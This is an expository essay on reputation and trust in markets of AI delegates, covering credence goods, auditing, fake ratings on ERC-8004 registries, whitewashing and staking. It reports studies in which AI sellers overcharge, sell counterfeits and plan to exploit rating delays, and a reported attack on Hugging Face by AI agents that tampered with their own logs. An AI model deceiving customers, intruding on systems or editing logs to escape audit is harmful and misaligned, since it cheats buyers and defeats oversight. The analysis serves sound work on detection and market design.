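The buyer of a used pump will notice a leak sooner or later, but buyers can't judge the quality of some goods and services even afterwards. Economists call these *credence goods*. Suppose a repair firm's delegate reports that the firm replaced a worn seal. The pump works, but its owner can't tell whether the old seal was worn or whether anybody replaced it. Medical treatment and car repairs often raise the same problem. Bargaining does too, since Haiku's users could not tell that a different agent would have got them more.

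Taxi rides in an unfamiliar city are another example. In a 2013 study, Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues sent testers on the same routes through Athens, some posing as locals and others as strangers. Drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city, and these passengers would normally have no way to find out.

Ratings work better when buyers learn the quality of what they bought. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), AI sellers offered used cars to AI buyers, who rated them after each purchase. Honest sellers kept near-perfect ratings, while deceptive sellers' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. The buyers, which ran on frontier models, didn't use this difference consistently. But even when nine of the twelve sellers were deceptive, those nine took only 10 to 17 percent of the revenue.

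With credence goods, customers may keep returning to an expert who cheats them. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) simulated a market where AI experts had to solve an AI customer's problem but could bill for a major treatment when a minor one was enough. The experts always overcharged, except those designed to dislike unequal outcomes. Caring about the total gain didn't make an expert honest, because overcharging only moves money from customer to expert. Every customer still chose to see an expert, since they could expect to do better even at the inflated price than by staying away.

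### Harm spread along a chain

Suppose a homeowner's delegate asks a comparison agent about pumps, the comparison agent asks a wholesaler's agent, and the wholesaler's agent asks the shop's agent. The shop's agent replies that nobody has reported a leak since the last repair. The wholesaler's agent passes this on as "no reported leaks", and the comparison agent shortens it to "no leaks". The homeowner receives a false statement, although each change affected only a few words.

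Prices can drift in the same way. If three agents each add a third of the $2.45 overcharge, an observer needs almost 1,200 deals per agent to detect any one of them. Testing the final price still takes only 130 deals, but the result doesn't show which agent to avoid. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), a study of AI pricing agents, describes a similar limit in statistical tests of market prices, which can reveal something suspicious but need data from the whole market and may not identify the agent responsible.

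### Whether language models recognise extortion

An agent that can see how its partner behaves still has to interpret that behavior correctly. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested this with a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, mutual cooperation earned both players 3 points and mutual defection earned both 1, while a lone defector earned 5 and its partner nothing.

Each model played against fixed strategies of a kind that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. The strongest extortionist never cooperates after its partner has defected. It cooperates 69 percent of the time after a round in which both cooperated, and 54 percent of the time after a round in which only its partner did. Over a long game, a player who always cooperates with it scores about 1.9 points a round, while the extortionist scores about 3.7. A player who always defected would score 1, so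 giving in is better for the player than refusing, as it is for an overcharged buyer with no other seller. The generous strategies always cooperate after their partner has cooperated, and sometimes cooperate after it has defected.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model cooperated with generous partners than with extortionate ones, and how much less often it cooperated after a betrayal than after a round of mutual cooperation.

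| Model | Extra cooperation with generous partners | Drop after a betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 53 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 33 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7 | 14 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | 2 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −12 | −28 |

Llama cooperated more with partners who exploited it, and more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. Jung and colleagues then reminded two of the models that the best move in one round may not give the highest total. The reminder raised Qwen's first figure from 53 to 80 but made little difference to Llama.

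In a separate test, the models met strangers for a single round and saw a score summarizing each stranger's recent conduct. Together, Llama and Gemma cooperated 37 points more often with high scorers than with low scorers, although they had barely distinguished the two kinds of partner from experience. A weak delegate may therefore benefit more from a clear public record than from its own history with a partner.

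All five models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and frontier models may do much better. But the game was also easier than trade, because the models saw every move their partners made.

### Obvious harm by an unknown agent

Serious harm can be obvious without statistics, but the victim may still not know who caused it. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company detected the intrusion within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company had logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and reconstructed the timeline within hours, but still didn't know which model had powered the agents.

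The provider, OpenAI, identified the source of the intrusion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It said so publicly the next day. Even then, the two companies gave different accounts of how the agents had got in, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

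About 700 agents took part in the attack, so a bad rating for any one of them would have warned almost nobody. A bad rating for the provider would have been more useful, but only OpenAI's records could justify one, and the company took a week to realise its agents were involved. A provider whose delegates overcharge strangers by $2.45 has less reason to check its records, and no public investigation pressing it to do so.

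### Pooled records

Pooling records across copies of the same model can make up for the shortage of evidence about each agent. In Project Deal, Anthropic found the price gap only when it pooled the deals in this way.

The pooled deals have to be comparable, which is easier to ensure for identical goods, such as loaves of bread, than for goods that vary, such as used pumps. Pooling deals by model also averages over the different principals who use that model. If one principal in ten instructs its delegate to take an extra $2.45 per deal, the average rises by only 25 cents, and detecting that would take about 12,500 deals.

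Evidence also takes time to accumulate, and a seller can exploit the delay. In the simulated market of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), about a quarter of the AI sellers' listings were counterfeits passed off as high quality. Checks of the sellers' reasoning found signs of a plan to exploit the lag in ratings 16 percent of the time.

### Test transactions

An auditor who already knows the facts of a case needs far fewer deals to detect exploitation. In a 2016 study, Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter took computers with a known fault to repair shops. The average bill was about €70, and it rose by more than 80 percent when the shop heard that an insurer would pay. An ordinary customer, who wouldn't have known the fault, could not have told how much of the bill was justified.

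A similar test could work on the pump shop. One tester sells the shop a leaking pump and discloses the leak, and a second tester buys the pump back. If the shop's delegate conceals such leaks 30 percent of the time, ten attempts have a 97 percent chance of catching it at least once. Unlike a high price, a concealed leak is direct evidence of deception.

Testers have to resemble the likely victims. A tester who seemed to know Athens would have missed some of the detours, and one that uses a strong model to bargain may miss a delegate that exploits only weak ones. The delegate may also recognise the test, which is a problem for behavioural evaluations too. *Faithful yet Collusive* raises this problem for audits that present pricing agents with hypothetical moves by competitors. A real purchase should be harder to recognise than a simulated one, but it costs more.

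### Logs

Test purchases cover only the tester's own deals, but a delegate's logs can cover every deal it makes. An auditor with access to the logs can compare what the delegate told a buyer with the information it had at the time.

Automated auditors still make many mistakes. The one in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) flags a log if it classifies one action as malicious or three as suspicious. Without the rule about suspicious actions, a full audit would catch 61.7 percent of the harmful logs and wrongly flag 7.4 percent of the harmless ones. At those rates, it would flag 12 exploiters and 73 innocent delegates among the 1,000 above. The rule about suspicious actions catches more exploiters but also raises more false alarms.

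A quick first check can at least reduce the processing that audits require. In two small simulations in the same paper, using such a check to decide which logs needed a full audit cut the text the auditing model had to process by more than 80 percent, without changing what it detected.

A person should still be able to read the evidence behind a flag. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) found that automated detectors could apply their rules correctly and still give a misleading description of what an agent had done. It used arithmetic and chemistry tasks, which leave less room for interpretation than bargaining does.

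Logs are also less useful if the agent can edit them. Forlini reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had a large project to tamper with logs of their own actions. If both sides of a negotiation sign each message and keep a copy, neither can quietly rewrite it later. But the copies would not include the delegate's private price limit, so the buyer alone could not use them to expose a false minimum.

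### Forgiving thresholds

Honest sellers get some unjustified complaints, and in the models of reciprocity with errors, one mistaken bad mark can lead to others. A register can reduce this damage by ignoring complaints up to a certain level.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a rule for a marketplace that receives complaints but can't check sellers' claims about their products. The rule ignores complaints up to a level slightly above what honest sellers normally attract, then lowers a seller's rating in proportion to the excess. It also penalises highly rated sellers more for each excess complaint, on the assumption that buyers examine these sellers' claims less closely and so complain less often. In simulations, honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89 percent when every complaint counted against them.

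The penalty protected buyers mainly by sending fewer of them to dishonest sellers. By itself, it hardly changed what the AI sellers wrote. They invented far fewer product features only when they also received a note after each fall in their rating, with instructions to reconsider what they had changed.

Forgiveness is also reliable only when a seller has made enough sales. Suppose 5 percent of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and the register ignores complaint rates up to 7.5 percent. An honest seller has about a 13 percent chance of exceeding that limit by bad luck after 100 sales, but almost no chance after 1,000.

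A careful exploiter can stay just under the limit. If 60 percent of misled buyers complain, a seller can mislead about 4.5 percent of its customers before its complaint rate reaches 7.5 percent. When Yang and colleagues told language models to exploit the allowance, the models exceeded it and lost their ratings. However, the models tested were older ones such as GPT-4.1 mini, and stronger models may judge the limit better.

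A seller can mislead more customers without a penalty when fewer of the misled buyers complain. If only 20 percent of them complain, the seller can mislead about one customer in six. With a credence good, misled buyers may complain no more often than satisfied ones, and the seller can then mislead every customer without a penalty.

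## Fake ratings and fake identities

The complaint thresholds above depend on complaints and ratings coming from real customers, but a seller can invent customers. If a pump shop runs forty accounts that praise it, a few true reports of leaks hardly lower its average rating, and buyers who suspect this have reason to ignore the whole record.

### One party behind many accounts

A network without a central authority can't reliably tell how many parties are behind its accounts, as Douceur (2002) shows in *The Sybil Attack*. An account could try to prove that it belongs to a separate party by doing something one party couldn't do for several accounts at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member. If that member uses a phone, a seller that rents a thousand times a phone's computing power can pass as a thousand buyers.

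The network also has to test every account at the same time. Otherwise the seller can use one computer to solve the puzzles for any number of accounts, one after another.

Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't help much. Suppose the network accepts anyone ten members vouch for. A seller that already has ten accounts can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even a seller with the resources for only one account can get more if members test newcomers' resources at different times. In a network of 1,000 honest members, it can present a different identity to each group of ten and get 100 identities accepted.

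Douceur concludes that in a large network, only an authority that certifies identities can prevent one party from posing as many. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that the authority must ensure that each party gets exactly one identity. The signatures that agents use today don't meet this requirement, because one company can generate as many keys as it wants.

### Scores that treat all accounts alike

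A scoring formula can't fully replace such an authority. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied rules that calculate scores only from the pattern of ratings between accounts, regardless of who owns them. As Traupman summarises their result, any system whose scores would stay the same if the accounts swapped names is open to Sybil attacks.

An attacker can copy a market's pattern of ratings. Imagine a market with 50 accounts, in which an honest shop has the best score. The attacker creates 50 fake accounts and has them rate each other exactly as the real ones do. The market now contains two identical networks of ratings, so a scoring rule that ignores names must give the honest shop and its fake copy the same score. The attacker can then trade as the fake shop.

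A rule can avoid this by treating some accounts differently from others. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) note in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that Cheng and Friedman also proved some rules of this kind to be Sybil-proof. For example, a buyer can measure trust from its own position. Suppose it trusts a wholesaler up to $100, and the wholesaler trusts an exploiter up to $20. If trust can only pass along these links, the fake accounts behind the exploiter can get at most $20 of the buyer's trust in total, however many there are. But each buyer sees different scores, and a buyer with no past dealings sees none.

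### Starting from trusted raters

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed a method to keep fake files off file-sharing networks. It gives each member a single trust score that is the same for everyone on the network. Each member divides one unit of trust among the others in proportion to its good experiences with them, so a fake account can't gain influence by submitting huge numbers. The system then weights each member's opinions by how much the others trust that member. Since this changes the scores, it repeats the calculation until they stop changing.

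By itself, the weighting fails badly against a group that only praises its own members, because trust flows into the group and never leaves. EigenTrust therefore makes every member give a fixed share of its trust to a set of accounts chosen in advance, such as the network's designers. If a is that share, and honest members are fooled into giving a share e of the rest to the fakes, the fakes' share T of all trust satisfies

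T = (1 − a) × (T + e × (1 − T)).

With e = 2 percent and no trusted set (a = 0), the only solution is T = 1, so the fakes get all the trust. With a = 15 percent, they get about 10 percent. Creating more fake accounts doesn't raise this figure, but if one in ten members of the trusted set secretly belongs to the group, its share rises to about 19 percent. Kamvar and colleagues stress that no member of the trusted set may belong to such a group, but leave open how to choose the set. Whoever chooses it acts as the central authority that Douceur called for.

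EigenTrust also assumes that members who supply good files give honest ratings. An exploiter could deal fairly to gain influence as a rater. *SybilGuard* (Yu et al., 2008) warns that fake accounts can also behave well at first. EigenTrust also gives a member a score of zero when bad experiences with it outnumber good ones, so a known cheat looks the same as a stranger.

### An open registry for AI agents

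Ethereum's ERC-8004 has no trusted set. It defines three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file describing the agent. The Reputation Registry stores ratings. The Validation Registry would store the results of independent checks, such as a second party rerunning the agent's work.

The rules for ratings in Ethereum's *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) became looser as the standard developed. Originally, an agent had to give each customer permission to rate it when accepting a task. A later draft kept this requirement and limited scores to between 0 and 100. In the version now in use, anyone except an agent's owner or operators can rate it without permission, and the score can be almost any number. Requiring permission did not stop sellers from approving their own fake customers, as the later draft acknowledged, but it made it harder for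 outsiders to attack a rival's score.

Developers also decide what a score means. The same field can hold a star rating, a response time or an agent's revenue in dollars, so a simple average may combine unrelated measurements.

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating made on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, the three blockchains with the most activity, between the launch in early 2026 and 13 May.

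| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Working agents (valid file that lists a service) | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once flagged ratings are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

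Many registrations are empty placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 percent of agents have no link to a description. The share of working agents may be lower than the table suggests, since listing a service doesn't prove that it runs. On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged reviewers wrote nearly all the ratings.

### How the flagging works

A new blockchain account usually needs someone to send it currency for transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues traced the first payment each reviewer received to its sender, then did the same for that sender, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose payments led back to the same source, including across blockchains.

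This method can flag innocent people. Two strangers may receive money from the same account because they withdrew it from the same cryptocurrency exchange, or because they use the same app and it pays its customers' first fees. Xiong and colleagues excluded sources that are smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but they don't report excluding exchanges' ordinary accounts or estimating how often the method is wrong. The method can also miss fakes, because a careful attacker could fund each account from a different exchange. The true shares of coordinated reviewers could therefore be higher or lower than those in the table.

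The largest groups are unlikely to be coincidental, given how their reviewers behaved. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers traced to one source wrote 21,863 ratings, almost three quarters of the chain's total. On Base, a separate check of accounts funded through contracts found 80 that one operator had paid for. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them did nothing afterwards.

Coordinated ratings don't always promote the agent, however. Most of the ratings from the BNB group were exactly 70, a lukewarm score. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of these ratings may come from automated tests or from platforms trying to look busy, but a buyer still can't use them to learn how an agent treats its customers.

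### The price of a better score

If ratings can't exceed 100, the number of perfect ratings needed to raise an agent's average to a target is

existing ratings × (target − current average) / (100 − target),

rounded up. An agent with 10 ratings that average 80 needs 10 × 10 / 10 = 10 more ratings of 100 to reach 90. On Base, the median fee for a rating was $0.0027, so all ten would cost about 3 cents. On Ethereum they would cost 55 cents.

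The registry itself does not cap ratings at 100, so one rating of 190 would have the same effect. The most-rated agent has 1,552 ratings, and one more of about −155,000 would reduce its average from 99.9 to zero.

Xiong and colleagues compare these costs with what agents earn. Among agents on Base whose payments they could trace, the median had received $0.70, 259 times the cost of one rating. This ratio overstates the incentive to cheat, because it counts an agent's whole income rather than the extra sales from a better score. But at a quarter of a cent each, fake ratings are profitable even if they raise sales only slightly.

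### The designers' reply

The protocol's designers see the registry as a base layer that makes ratings public in a common format, on which others will build the scoring. They never offered the raw average as a measure of trust. They warn in their draft that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputations of fake agents, and the registry's summary function requires users to choose which reviewers to count.

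This defence is reasonable up to a point. Xiong and colleagues could trace the coordinated reviewers only because the data are public, and outsiders can't audit a private marketplace in this way. But once a scoring service discards the flagged ratings, it has none left for 87 percent of rated agents on Base.

Some of the additions could even reward fake ratings. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed scoring layer, halves the score of an agent with one rating and gives full weight to the score of an agent with at least 1,024. At Base's median fee, 1,024 ratings cost $2.76. The proposal also lets certain accounts deduct points for misconduct, which could help if someone trustworthy controls those accounts. Ethereum's *ERC-8126* proposes a risk score based on security checks of the agent. This relies less on customers' ratings, but a secure agent can still lie about a rival's price.

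There is little sign of improvement since May. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (OB-David) analysed Ethereum data up to 9 June and found that more active agents tended to have higher adjusted reputations. This is weak reassurance because coordinated accounts can generate activity as well as ratings. A September guide by Singh (2026) still describes the same three registries. No later study appears to have counted coordinated reviewers on all three blockchains, so the May figures are the best available. However, a market this young may have changed considerably since then.

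### How real customers distort ratings

Ratings can mislead even when every reviewer is a real customer. On eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other publicly, so a buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return. In a 2013 study, Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels found signs of this retaliation in eBay's data. In their laboratory experiments, ratings became more informative and trade more efficient when neither side could see the other's rating before submitting its own, or when buyers could also rate sellers without being rated back.

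In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Tobias Klein, Christian Lambertz and Konrad Stahl reported in 2016 that buyer satisfaction then rose, but sellers did not leave the market at a higher rate. They concluded that existing sellers had started to treat buyers better. Protecting honest critics can therefore improve how sellers behave as well as the accuracy of ratings.

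Unhappy buyers also tend to leave no rating. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found in 2015 that the average eBay seller had 99.3 percent positive ratings and the median seller had 100 percent. They proposed dividing positive ratings by all sales instead of by all ratings. A seller with 600 positive ratings, 5 negative ratings and 395 unrated sales would score 60 percent on this measure and 99 percent on the usual one. In a field experiment, eBay showed some buyers more of the sellers who did well on the new measure, and those buyers were more likely to return to the site.

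AI delegates could reduce some of these distortions. A buyer's delegate can file a report after every purchase, including when a person would be too bored or embarrassed to do so. But a seller's delegate can retaliate just as consistently, and its principal could tell it to threaten retaliation before the buyer has written anything. The case for hiding ratings until both sides have submitted them is therefore at least as strong for delegates as for people.

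### Requiring a payment

The most obvious defence against invented customers is to accept ratings only from accounts that have paid the seller. Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier tested this indirectly in 2014 by comparing reviews of the same hotels on two websites. Anyone could post a review on Tripadvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked through it. Hotels close to an independent competitor had relatively more bad reviews on Tripadvisor, which suggests that competitors had written some of them.

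Sellers can get round a payment rule by paying for the purchases themselves. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio reported in 2022 on Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through Facebook groups. The reviewers bought the product normally, left five-star reviews and got their money back from the seller. Ratings and sales rose at first. After the recruiting stopped, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew.

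A seller that controls both accounts needs no recruits, because it is paying itself. On a platform that takes 5 percent of each sale, a fake $10 purchase costs 50 cents, so the ten ratings in the example would cost $5 instead of 3 cents. On a blockchain without commissions, they would still cost almost nothing. A payment rule works better against attacks on competitors, since the attacker has to buy from the competitor and can't get the money back.

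The rule also requires someone to check the payment. ERC-8004 lets reviewers attach a proof of payment, but nobody has to verify it. On Base, 770 ratings came with a claimed proof, and the method flagged 92.6 percent of them, the same share as for ratings without one.

A strict payment rule would also exclude some useful witnesses, such as a buyer who catches a delegate lying and walks away before paying.

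### Medians and limits on each reviewer

Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median (middle) rating instead of the average, which keeps a single extreme rating from doing much damage. They also recommend limiting how much each reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

An attacker needs about as many fake ratings as honest ones to control a median. That gives little protection when the average rated agent has two to seven ratings, depending on the blockchain. Outnumbering even the 1,552 ratings of the most-rated agent would cost about $4.20 on Base.

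Medians also hide occasional cheating. If a shop conceals leaks in one sale out of ten and the other buyers all rate it 100, its median stays at 100 no matter how low the cheated buyers rate it. An average or a complaint rate would show that something had gone wrong.

### Deposits

Xiong and colleagues also suggest making reviewers put down a deposit that they lose if someone successfully disputes the rating. With a $5 deposit and a one in five chance of getting caught each time, ten fake ratings would cost $10 on average. But if reviewers get their deposits back after a week, a seller can reuse the same $5 for one fake account after another, so the deposit has to stay locked for as long as the rating counts. Douceur identified the same reuse problem with puzzles.

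Deposits discourage honest reviewers too. The cheated pump buyer gains nothing from warning others, yet has to tie up $5 and risk losing it if the shop disputes the report. Somebody also has to decide these disputes.

### Verified persons

Another option is to count each verified person or firm once, no matter how many accounts it has. This suits delegates, because one principal may have good reasons to run hundreds. It would also stop an owner from rating its own agent through a second account, which ERC-8004's ban on self-rating can't do.

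One drawback of filtering ratings by reviewer is a loss of privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* points out that filtering ERC-8004's ratings this way requires identifiable reviewers, and that anyone can list all the ratings a customer has given an agent and may infer how the customer trades. Cryptographic credentials could let reviewers prove that they are distinct people without showing who they are.

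Verification still can't stop real people from selling their ratings, as Amazon's recruited reviewers did. If a verified person charges $5 for a false rating, raising the agent in the example from 80 to 90 costs $50. That is almost two thousand times the present price on Base and probably too much for a bakery, but it is very little compared with what a delegate could hope to gain by cheating on the sale of a house.

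## Abandoning a bad reputation and starting again

A seller that has cheated its customers may find it easier to change its name than to bury the complaints under fake praise. If a new name is free and buyers treat newcomers no worse than established sellers, this whitewashing removes the whole punishment for cheating. Buyers can prevent it by treating newcomers worse, but this also hurts honest newcomers.

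### Why honest newcomers pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large market where some traders leave after each round and the same number of newcomers arrive. Traders meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the past actions taken under each name, but anyone can take a new name without penalty.

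If names were permanent, traders could keep each other honest by cheating anyone who had cheated without cause in the previous round. When new names cost nothing, a cheater can escape this punishment by returning as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick propose a convention called "paying your dues", in which newcomers cooperate with established traders even though those traders often cheat them.

Suppose 10 percent of traders leave each round, and a trader gains 1 by cheating and then returns under a new name. In a round when established traders collect dues, a newcomer that meets an established trader gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. A newcomer that meets another newcomer loses the 1 it would have collected in dues as an established trader. The average loss is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, and the trader has a 90 percent chance of still being in the market, so the expected loss is 1.71. Established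 traders therefore need to collect dues in only about 58 percent of rounds to offset the gain of 1 from cheating.

Each time they do, the pair gets 1 in total instead of 2. The market loses about 5 percent of what full cooperation would bring. Newcomers who stay can recover part of their dues from later arrivals, but the average trader is still about half a point worse off over its time in the market.

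Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large market with occasional mistakes, no stable convention does much better than charging newcomers dues. An established name has to be worth more than a new one, and transferring money from newcomers to established traders is the least wasteful way to create that difference. Punishing newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated would spare them very little, because in a large market somebody cheats by mistake in almost every round.

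By this reasoning, restricting newcomers to small deals is more wasteful than dues, because nobody receives what the newcomer gives up. But every deal in the model is the same size. In a real market, small first deals also limit how much a dishonest newcomer can take, which may justify the waste.

Real markets put newcomers at a disadvantage in several ways. Friedman and Resnick mention that new eBay sellers may have to accept lower prices, and that sellers may make new buyers wait until a cheque clears. When people traded *Magic* playing cards online, a trader without a reputation had to send a card first and hope to get one in return.

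How long newcomers pay dues depends on how quickly buyers learn about them. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and found that after 25 transactions, buyers could identify a seller's type correctly more than 95 percent of the time. If a new pump seller has to offer a $10 discount on each of its first 25 sales, its dues come to $250. That deters whitewashing only if the seller expects to gain less than $250 from cheating under each name. A seller that can take $1,000 will behave well for 25 sales, cheat, and pay the $250 again under a new name. A busy delegate might complete 25 sales in an hour, so a waiting period measured in sales may be very short.

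### Entry fees and once-only names

A marketplace can replace dues with an entry fee for each new name. Established traders then have no reason to cheat newcomers. If it shares the fees among its members, no money is lost overall, but people who stay only briefly don't get their fee back, and others may stay just to collect a share of the fees.

If the marketplace keeps the fees, it has to set one fee that suits everyone. Friedman and Resnick imagine a market where money matters a hundred times less to rich traders than to poor ones. With the payoffs above, a fee would have to exceed 111 to stop a rich trader from cheating for a gain of 1. A poor trader expects to earn 10 in total before leaving and won't pay more than that to enter, so no single fee can both deter rich traders from cheating and admit poor ones. The same problem arises when traders make deals of different sizes, since a fee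 that a bakery can afford will not deter somebody who sells houses.

Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is a name that each person can get only once in a given market. An intermediary issues it without learning which name belongs to whom:

1. The trader creates a new pair of cryptographic keys and disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number. It signs the request with the key for its real identity.
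2. The intermediary checks that this person has not already received a name for this market, then signs the disguised key.
3. The trader removes the disguise. The intermediary's signature is still valid, and the trader can show it to others as proof that this is its only such name.

Traders can still use ordinary names, but others will distrust those who do. A trader with a once-only name can be trusted from the first deal, because a bad record will stay with them for as long as they trade in that market.

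The method also has drawbacks. Two competing intermediaries could each give the same person a name unless they shared their lists, so Friedman and Resnick expect a monopoly. They would control it through an auction and audits. A person can also borrow a friend's identity to get a second name. Finally, somebody has to decide how broad a market each name covers. A name that covers all online trade makes a bad record harder to escape, but it also lets customers see that the same shop sells both sex toys and children's toys.

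Once-only names show that traders can be accountable without revealing who they are. Ford and Strauss (2008) blame disposable accounts, not anonymity, for the lack of accountability online, and propose giving people one pseudonym each at gatherings they attend in person. Moore (2018) similarly points out that a durable identity need not be a real name, as long as it is stable in a particular setting. However, these schemes allot names per person, so a firm with many employees could collect many names.

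### A good name attracts more to steal

In Friedman and Resnick's model, a cheat gains the same amount whatever its reputation. But real customers trust a well-known agent with larger orders, so it can steal more than an unknown one. Gatta and colleagues build their model around this problem. The values in the table are for an example.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation level | How good the agent's ratings are, from 0 to 1 | Varies |
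| Depth of record | How much recent evidence supports the ratings, from 0 to 1 | Varies |
| Entrusted volume | The business customers give the agent each period, which grows with level and depth | At most 1 |
| Extractable share | The part of the volume an agent can take by cheating | 0.5 |
| Fee | What an honest agent earns per unit of volume | 0.05 |
| Reset cost | The direct cost of returning to business after cheating | 0.1 |
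| Stake | A deposit, as a share of volume, that a cheat loses | To be set |
| Capital cost | What the agent gives up each period per unit of deposit | 0.02 |

Requiring a deposit is called *staking*, and confiscating it is called *slashing*. An honest agent earns the fee, minus the cost of the deposit and of doing good work. An agent that cheats takes the extractable share at once, loses its deposit, pays the reset cost and continues with a worse reputation or a new name.

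Gatta and colleagues set the volume to the square root of the product of level and depth in their numerical work. An agent with a level of 0.9 and a depth of 0.1 attracts a volume of 0.3. If its depth rises to 0.9, its volume also rises to 0.9. Its fees then triple from 0.015 to 0.045 a period, which gives it more to lose. But what it could take by cheating also triples, from 0.15 to 0.45, while the reset cost stays at 0.1.

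Which effect is stronger depends on how much the agent values future income. Gatta and colleagues derive exact conditions for a simplified case where reputations hardly change, so an honest agent keeps its present volume and one that starts again stays near the bottom. The next table applies their formulas to the example, with no stake and a new name that attracts a volume of 0.01. The patient agent values next period's income at 95 percent of this period's, and the impatient one at 80 percent.

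| | Reset costs 0.1 | Reset is free |
|---|---|---|
| Patient agent | Always honest | Cheats if its volume is below 0.19 |
| Impatient agent | Cheats if its volume is above 0.39 | Always cheats |

At full volume, fees of 0.05 a period are worth 1 in total to the patient agent (0.05 / 0.05), twice the 0.5 it could take by cheating. They are worth only 0.25 to the impatient agent (0.05 / 0.2), which does better by taking 0.5 and paying 0.1 to start again. At a volume of 0.2, the impatient agent would gain nothing by cheating and starting again, because it would steal only 0.1, the same amount as the reset costs.

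A high rating is therefore a reason to trust the patient agent more and the impatient agent less. Patience in this model partly reflects how often customers arrive, so an agent with steady business has more reason to protect its reputation than one with occasional large orders.

When an agent can take a new name without penalty, even a patient agent cheats if it has little reputation, because its current name is hardly better than a new one. It then cheats again under each new name.

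The simplified case makes reputation look more effective in one respect, because a cheat never rebuilds its business. When Gatta and colleagues solved the full model by computer, the formulas closely matched the results when reputations changed slowly. As reputations responded faster, the boundary between honesty and cheating moved away from where the formulas placed it, and a better reputation no longer had the same effect on the temptation to cheat everywhere.

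### How large the stake must be

A marketplace might want a stake large enough that cheating never pays more than honesty in the current period. Gatta and colleagues' condition for this is

stake ≥ (extractable share − fee − reset cost / maximum volume) / (1 − capital cost).

In the example, the deposit is (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.1) / 0.98, or about 36 percent of volume. With that deposit, an agent at full volume gains about 0.043 by cheating (0.5 − 0.357 − 0.1) and the same by staying honest, since it earns a fee of 0.05 and gives up 0.007 on the deposit.

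This short-run threshold ignores future income, so it isn't the full condition for honesty. In the simplified case above, a stake of about 17 percent is enough to keep the impatient agent honest at any volume, and the patient agent needs no stake.

The model's other simplifications make the threshold too low. It leaves out the cost of good work, which a cheat can save. If that cost is 0.03 a period, the required stake rises to about 39 percent of volume. The model also assumes that a cheat always loses its stake. If cheats lost it only half the time and nothing else changed, the required stake would be about 73 percent. Buyers rarely discover a lie about a lowest price, so perhaps no practical stake is large enough to deter one.

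Buyers can also limit what they entrust to an agent. The impatient agent in the example cheats only above a volume of 0.39, so a lower cap would keep it honest without any stake, though it would lose the rest of its business. The cap has to cover all the names one party controls, or the agent could cheat under several at once. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes a system for authorising payments in open AI markets, designed so that creating more identities within a group can't increase the total that honest agents outside the group are willing to risk on it. A reputation score sets no such limit, so an agent that pays whenever the score is high enough could lose any amount.

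### Who pays for stakes

Honest agents pay for stakes even if nobody cheats. In the example, locking up 36 percent of volume costs an honest agent about 14 percent of its fee. A small firm whose capital costs 4 percent a period instead of 2 would pay about 29 percent. An agent that handles $10,000 at a time would have to deposit almost $3,600, and an honest newcomer without that money can't enter. Stakes therefore shut out some of the same newcomers as entry fees, although an honest agent gets its stake back.

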